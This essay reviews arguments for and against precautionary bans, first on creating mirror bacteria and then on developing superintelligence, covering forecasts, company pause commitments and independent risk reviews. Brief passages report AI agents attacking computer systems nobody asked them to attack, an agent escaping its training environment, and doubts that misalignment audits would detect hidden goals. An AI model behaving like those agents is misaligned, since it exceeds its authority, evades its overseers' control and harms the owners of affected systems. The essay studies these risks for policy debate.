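In February 2025, after a meeting at Asilomar, California, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Conferences in Paris and Manchester followed. That July, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in a draft report, although nothing exists to enforce one. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a team that wanted to build mirror cells. Since the warning, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have announced that they will not fund research toward mirror organisms. The researchers who issued the warning know of nobody who is still trying to make one.

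Governments have been slower. As of July 2026, they had not yet set out any policy on mirror life, according to *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026).

Experts outside the original group are less sure than the Asilomar statement might suggest. The National Academies' proceedings record individual opinions rather than a consensus, and several participants thought that evidence needed to judge the threat was missing, such as how quickly an immune system would respond and whether mirror organisms could survive in the wild. In October 2025 the organizers of another workshop, in Washington, polled about 125 participants, many of them biosafety staff. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) reports the results. Asked how risky it would be to create mirror life, 36% did not know, 34% said very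 or extremely risky, and nobody said it carried no risk. On whether to prohibit research aimed at creating mirror organisms at this stage, 42% were unsure, 31% were against and 27% were in favor. The paper nonetheless lists as a point of consensus that "efforts to create self-replicating mirror organisms should not" proceed, which is hard to reconcile with that vote.

### Why RAND wants action before the first organism

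*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) covers what governments should do if the danger might be real. It takes the scientists' assessment as its starting point, so it is not further evidence of the danger.

Regulators usually watch a new technology develop and tighten the rules when harm appears. Kalra and colleagues think this would fail for mirror bacteria because there are few reliable warning signs, and containment may become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Treaties and laws take years to arrange, so Kalra and colleagues want the United States to begin now, while nobody can build the organism and nobody has much to lose by agreeing.

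Kalra and colleagues also want the United States to commit clearly to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. A country that made mirror bacteria first would gain no protection from anyone else's and would add another source of danger, unlike in some of the racing models, where a careful developer gains by finishing first. A secret program would also give rivals a reason to start their own. They therefore recommend working openly with other scientific powers, especially China, and backing the promise with monitoring and verification. Without such openness, a promise may reassure nobody, as happened with biological weapons.

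American restraint would not stop everyone. Kalra and colleagues expect that some people might try to create mirror life because they reject the warnings, think they can control the risks, or imagine they could use it as a targeted weapon. As with the unilateralist's curse, the scientists most likely to go ahead are those who believe the danger is exaggerated, so there are practical as well as intellectual reasons to take their arguments seriously.

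### Scientists who doubt the danger

Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms at the University of Texas, told Scientific American that a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. He later ranked mirror bacteria about 382nd on his list of threats to humanity. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, the chemist David Perrin points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses. He adds that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. Other scientists note that the sugar chains on cell surfaces already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and that immune systems recognize both.

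The evidence about immunity is the most serious challenge to the case against mirror bacteria, because the predicted human catastrophe depends on the bacteria evading the immune system. The objection about antibiotics is weaker, because computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, suggest that few existing antibiotics would work, and even a perfect drug could not treat wild animals and plants.

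Some critics think nobody can assess the danger yet. Ellington says risk assessment is very difficult because so much is unknown. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), the materials scientist Richard Robinson calls much of the discussion speculative, and another expert takes the threat "not at all" seriously because no one has come close to making mirror life. That last argument is about timing and doesn't rule out that the organism would be deadly once it exists.

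Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who first raised the concern with other scientists, replies that nobody has seriously attempted to refute the hypothesis. He thinks the main uncertainty is which mirror bacterium would be worst. This seems too confident, since there is no direct evidence on how the immune system would respond to a whole mirror cell or how well one would survive in the wild.

### Where to draw the line

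Almost everyone agrees that work on single mirror molecules should continue. Whether to build a mirror ribosome is harder to decide. Ribosomes assemble a cell's proteins, and a mirror one could make mirror drugs more cheaply than chemists can. It could not reproduce or infect anyone by itself, but any mirror cell would need one.

Kate Adamala would stop at the mirror ribosome because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, sees a fundamental gap between a ribosome and a living cell, and thinks a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience would prefer that nobody made mirror ribosomes, but could accept them if nobody ever put one in a cell. Even Ellington suggested at the National Academies' workshop that a mirror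 ribosome might be a red line.

Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the 2024 warning, wants the line drawn well short of a mirror organism, so that a small violation does not put the world at risk. But drawing the line earlier also forbids more of the useful research. Mirror bacteria were easy to rule out because they offer so little benefit. Mirror ribosomes offer more, so they need a separate calculation that includes how much they raise the chance that someone makes a mirror cell. Participants at the Washington workshop proposed "evidence gates", milestones at which officials would review the risks before letting work continue. These would help if Zhu is right about the gap, but the review might come too late if Adamala is right.

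### The verdict and the seven steps

The case against creating mirror bacteria is strongest in how it weighs benefits and accounts for irreversibility. Adamala and colleagues identify the benefits people would lose by not creating them, show that safer methods could supply most of those benefits, and explain why nobody could recall an organism that had spread. They also explain why they prefer a ban to managed development.

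"Confronting risks of mirror life" does not calculate expected harm. This omission matters little to the case against the bacteria themselves, but it leaves the argument about ribosomes unsupported. The paper also names no decision rule, although requiring "compelling evidence" of safety puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead. It does not estimate how far a ban would lower the risk. It proposes obstacles, such as monitoring purchases of mirror DNA components, that would make the work slow and expensive. These may hold back most people for a long time, but a single success could cause a catastrophe.

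The recommendation takes the form of a conditional moratorium, since evidence of safety would end it. The legal scholar Alta Charo warned the National Academies' workshop that a moratorium without criteria for ending it is a veiled prohibition, and Adamala and colleagues do not say what evidence would be compelling. Researchers can look for some of this evidence without making anything dangerous, by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules or testing which antibiotics would still work, which gives the moratorium some quasi-option value. But these experiments cannot show how a living population would behave in soil or the sea, so the moratorium may never end if lifting it also requires evidence on that point.

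## The dispute over prohibiting superintelligence

Biologists could recommend against creating mirror bacteria without estimating the danger, because people would give up so little by not creating them. Prohibiting superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all domains, could mean giving up a great deal. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The decision about superintelligence therefore depends much more on how likely a catastrophe is, and some informed forecasters' estimates of that probability differ by a factor of a hundred.

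### What forecasters expect

Some of the newest estimates are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In May and June 2026 the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. They answered for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers.

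| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% is an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, not necessarily of extinction. At today's population, that chance would mean about 80 million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, and about 800 million if it killed everyone.

Medians also don't show how much individuals disagree. The 2022 tournament behind Clancy's estimates, which ran from June to October according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, included forecasts of extinction itself. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and three-quarters of superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Participants could earn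 money by persuading others, but few changed their minds.

The two groups are much closer on smaller disasters. In the 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%. Members of the public said 35%.

People who agreed on the probability of extinction could still disagree about whether to prohibit superintelligence, because they could accept different levels of risk. The highest acceptable risk in Jones's model is 4.9% if AI only speeds up growth and 29% if people also live twice as long. Bostrom's limit is 97%. A 10% chance of extinction would exceed only the first limit, and a 0.38% chance would exceed none of them.

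### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on any of these figures. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. The estimates therefore rest on the forecaster's judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

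A good track record would be a reason to trust that judgment, but they doubt that anyone could have a relevant one. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same except when it is below 1%, in which case he says 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating tiny risks.

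That conclusion is too strong. Someone could count how many of the second forecaster's 1% forecasts came true. Given 300 such forecasts, probably none of the events would happen if the real chances were one in a million, but there would be a 95% chance of at least one if the real chances were 1%. The more serious problem, which counting past forecasts doesn't solve, is that skill at forecasting coups or epidemics is weak evidence of skill at forecasting superintelligence.

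Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict what people may do. They base this view on the political principle that a state should not limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to avoid restricting AI development and to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

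One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restrictions are "likely to increase" it, and that governments should also check that their policies would work if the risk were high. This is a good reply. In the invented example, a danger between 2% and 30% gives building an expected value between +82 and −170, a range that supports building no more than it supports stopping. The dispute is then about which option should be the default, as it was between the precautionary and proactionary principles.

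Another reader pointed out that it is unclear what these probabilities assume about efforts to prevent the catastrophe. In the 2026 survey, for example, some forecasters thought a catastrophe on that scale less likely because they expected earlier accidents to lead to protective rules. If a government cited their low estimates as a reason not to make rules, it would remove one of the reasons the estimates were low.

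### A ban, or a ban with conditions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a global ban on developing superintelligence. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers train AI rather than design each part, and so cannot choose the goals it ends up with. They say a superintelligence with goals even slightly different from ours would take resources that people need to live, and nobody would be able to correct the mistake.

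This verdict depends mainly on the probability. If every developer's superintelligence would be almost equally deadly, a careful developer gains nothing by finishing before a reckless one. The same belief supports severe enforcement. Yudkowsky and Soares would put even small groups of advanced chips under international monitoring and have governments destroy a forbidden data center if diplomacy failed. Few claims about a technology that does not yet exist deserve so much confidence, but opposing development does not require it. In the invented example, building is already worth −80 at a 20% probability of disaster. At that probability, however, the risk that enforcement leads to war matters more to the comparison, because a ban that might start a war is worth less than 0.

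The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition that would end only with strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will work safely and keep control. This makes it a conditional moratorium, as the Center for AI Safety calls it in a newsletter. The newsletter reports more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates and of political figures from the left and the right. The statement does not give a probability of harm.

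The statement's decision rule puts the burden of proof on developers and requires the consent of the people at risk, as Häggström also demanded. The institute's list of dangers includes lost jobs and lost freedoms as well as extinction. Consent is a separate requirement because proof that people could control a superintelligence would not settle who should control it. In the forum discussion *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), a commenter quotes a poll in which 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

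Neither condition is precise. The statement does not define what counts as a broad consensus, and the spread of forecasts suggests that consensus is a long way off. Alta Charo's warning about veiled prohibitions therefore applies too.

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, is mainly concerned with timing. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". RAND's researchers gave a similar reason for acting early on mirror life, but they could add that nobody yet had much to lose by agreeing, whereas AI companies and their governments already have a great deal to lose.

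### Limits on capability

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present these limits as a way to preserve human freedom and control while development continues. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes their promise that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

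Taken literally, that promise gives human control priority over any benefit, much as HSE's upper limit does for workers' lives. But the limit here applies to an AI's capabilities rather than the probability of harm. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of ten means that the uncertainty in the model's predictions is, on average, the same as in a choice among ten equally likely next words.

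Perplexity is much easier to measure than the chance of catastrophe. But two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their goals, safeguards and tools, so limiting perplexity controls the danger only as far as the two are related. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is more closely related to the danger. According to Constantin, they do not say where that limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Their proposal resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, which left the same questions open.

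### Slowing down without a general pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the comparison of AI to a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI. Likewise, in the invented example, building with safeguards was better than either building without them or never building. But safety research during a moratorium could also lower the risk, so this argument alone does not favor going ahead.

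He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that safe development was impossible. The argument about authoritarian states needs evidence about rivals. It would be much weaker if countries could verify a joint pause, though Gan's model suggests that such a pause gets harder to maintain as computing power grows.

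Two developments persuaded Amodei to support a slowdown. AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mostly because it increasingly helps build its successors. In an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a large group of AI agents also attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. They did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

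He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then, much as they could learn little about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. If researchers have to build systems to learn about them, scientists may not be able to reach the consensus that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for. It is also hard to know when a system has become informative but is not yet too dangerous to study.

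Amodei's proposed law would include risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators working inside companies, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic's first delays are short compared with the year or two he has in mind. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

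Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unrestrained commercial race is dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company could benefit from rules that slow its rivals, even if its concern is sincere. This conflict of interest is a good reason to have someone else make the decisions, but it does not show that slowing down is a mistake.

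### Preparing society instead

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the transformation will be limited by how fast people and organizations change. A company may discover drugs with AI in days, for example, but still need years of clinical trials. The paper develops the view in Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

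They criticize people who rely mainly on slowing AI's progress to keep society safe, and they want governments and other institutions to reform and become better able to withstand and recover from harm. They take this position because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available despite restrictions, and because they believe institutions will usually have time to respond.

As evidence about the pace of change, they report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote in a test of open-ended research. Progress could still be rapid, because AI can speed up human researchers without being able to replace them. Resilience would help against the smaller disasters that most forecasters expect, but much less against a superintelligence that could defeat the institutions that provide it, since a society cannot recover from extinction.

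| Position | Closest verdict | What mainly drives it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Prohibition | A very high probability of extinction | A reliable way to give AI the goals its developers intend |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Conditional moratorium | A rule that proof of safety and consent come first | Evidence that nobody can prove safety without building the system |
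| Altman and Brockman | Managed development | A limit on capability that protects human control | Evidence that capability scores are a poor guide to danger |
| Amodei | Managed development | What rivals would do under a ban, and what AI could achieve | A way to verify that rivals had also stopped |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Managed development | Slow institutions and widely available AI | A serious harm that spread too fast for institutions to respond |

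### Assessments that are supposed to trigger a stop

Some companies have promised to stop development if their own tests show too much danger. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a "Critical" level for the most dangerous capabilities. A model could reach this level for cyber risk by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The framework then committed OpenAI to halting further development until it had specified which safeguards and security measures would be strong enough for that level.

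OpenAI's models have since reached the Critical level for cyber risk, and OpenAI still considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". This is consistent with the framework, which made the halt temporary and let the company decide which safeguards were enough. Such a threshold is a conditional moratorium that the developer imposes on itself and can lift by itself. An accident can also lead a developer to stop. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from the closed computing environment where it was being trained. Stopping after an accident works only if people can recover from the accident.

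Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause alone, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. This argument raises the leaky ban problem again and depends on the same unproven claim about how rivals would behave. The reversal also shows that rivals deciding whether to stop have little reason to rely on a company's promise, since the company can withdraw it when competition gets harder.

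Anthropic still publishes risk assessments. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend, is low. It calls severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behavior in general "very unlikely". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They found the evidence inadequate to rule out misalignment and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

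That last doubt greatly reduces how much a reassuring report should lower our estimate of the risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that the assessment never raises a false alarm but would miss a high risk 80% of the time. A reassuring result would then lower that 10% chance only to about 8%. If the assessment missed a high risk only 10% of the time, the chance would fall to about 1%. METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic will also weaken as the models become more capable.

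Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. METR later got much more access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), leaves out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it as potentially helpful to competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

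A threshold is also of little use if people cannot agree whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic had revised its threshold for such automation since its previous risk report.

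Governments can intervene regardless of a company's test results. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, but only after the company had released them. The institute's median expert forecast is a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030, though restricting release would be too late if the danger begins during training.

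### Do states already have a legal duty to act?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law. Human rights law requires states to protect people's lives as well as to refrain from killing. They argue that the precautionary principle and human rights law together give states a duty to regulate AI before anyone has established how likely extinction is.

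The first step is disputed. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. In 2011, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described only a trend toward making precaution part of customary law. The right to life may be a firmer basis, but it most clearly protects people who already exist, so it does not obviously cover the loss of all later generations.

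Druzin and colleagues also set a low standard of evidence. They rely on general agreement that the risk is "non-zero", which is true of almost anything. That would be far too weak a basis for a ban, but they describe only a duty to regulate and reduce the risk. A state might therefore meet that duty by licensing AI developers and inspecting their work, without banning superintelligence.
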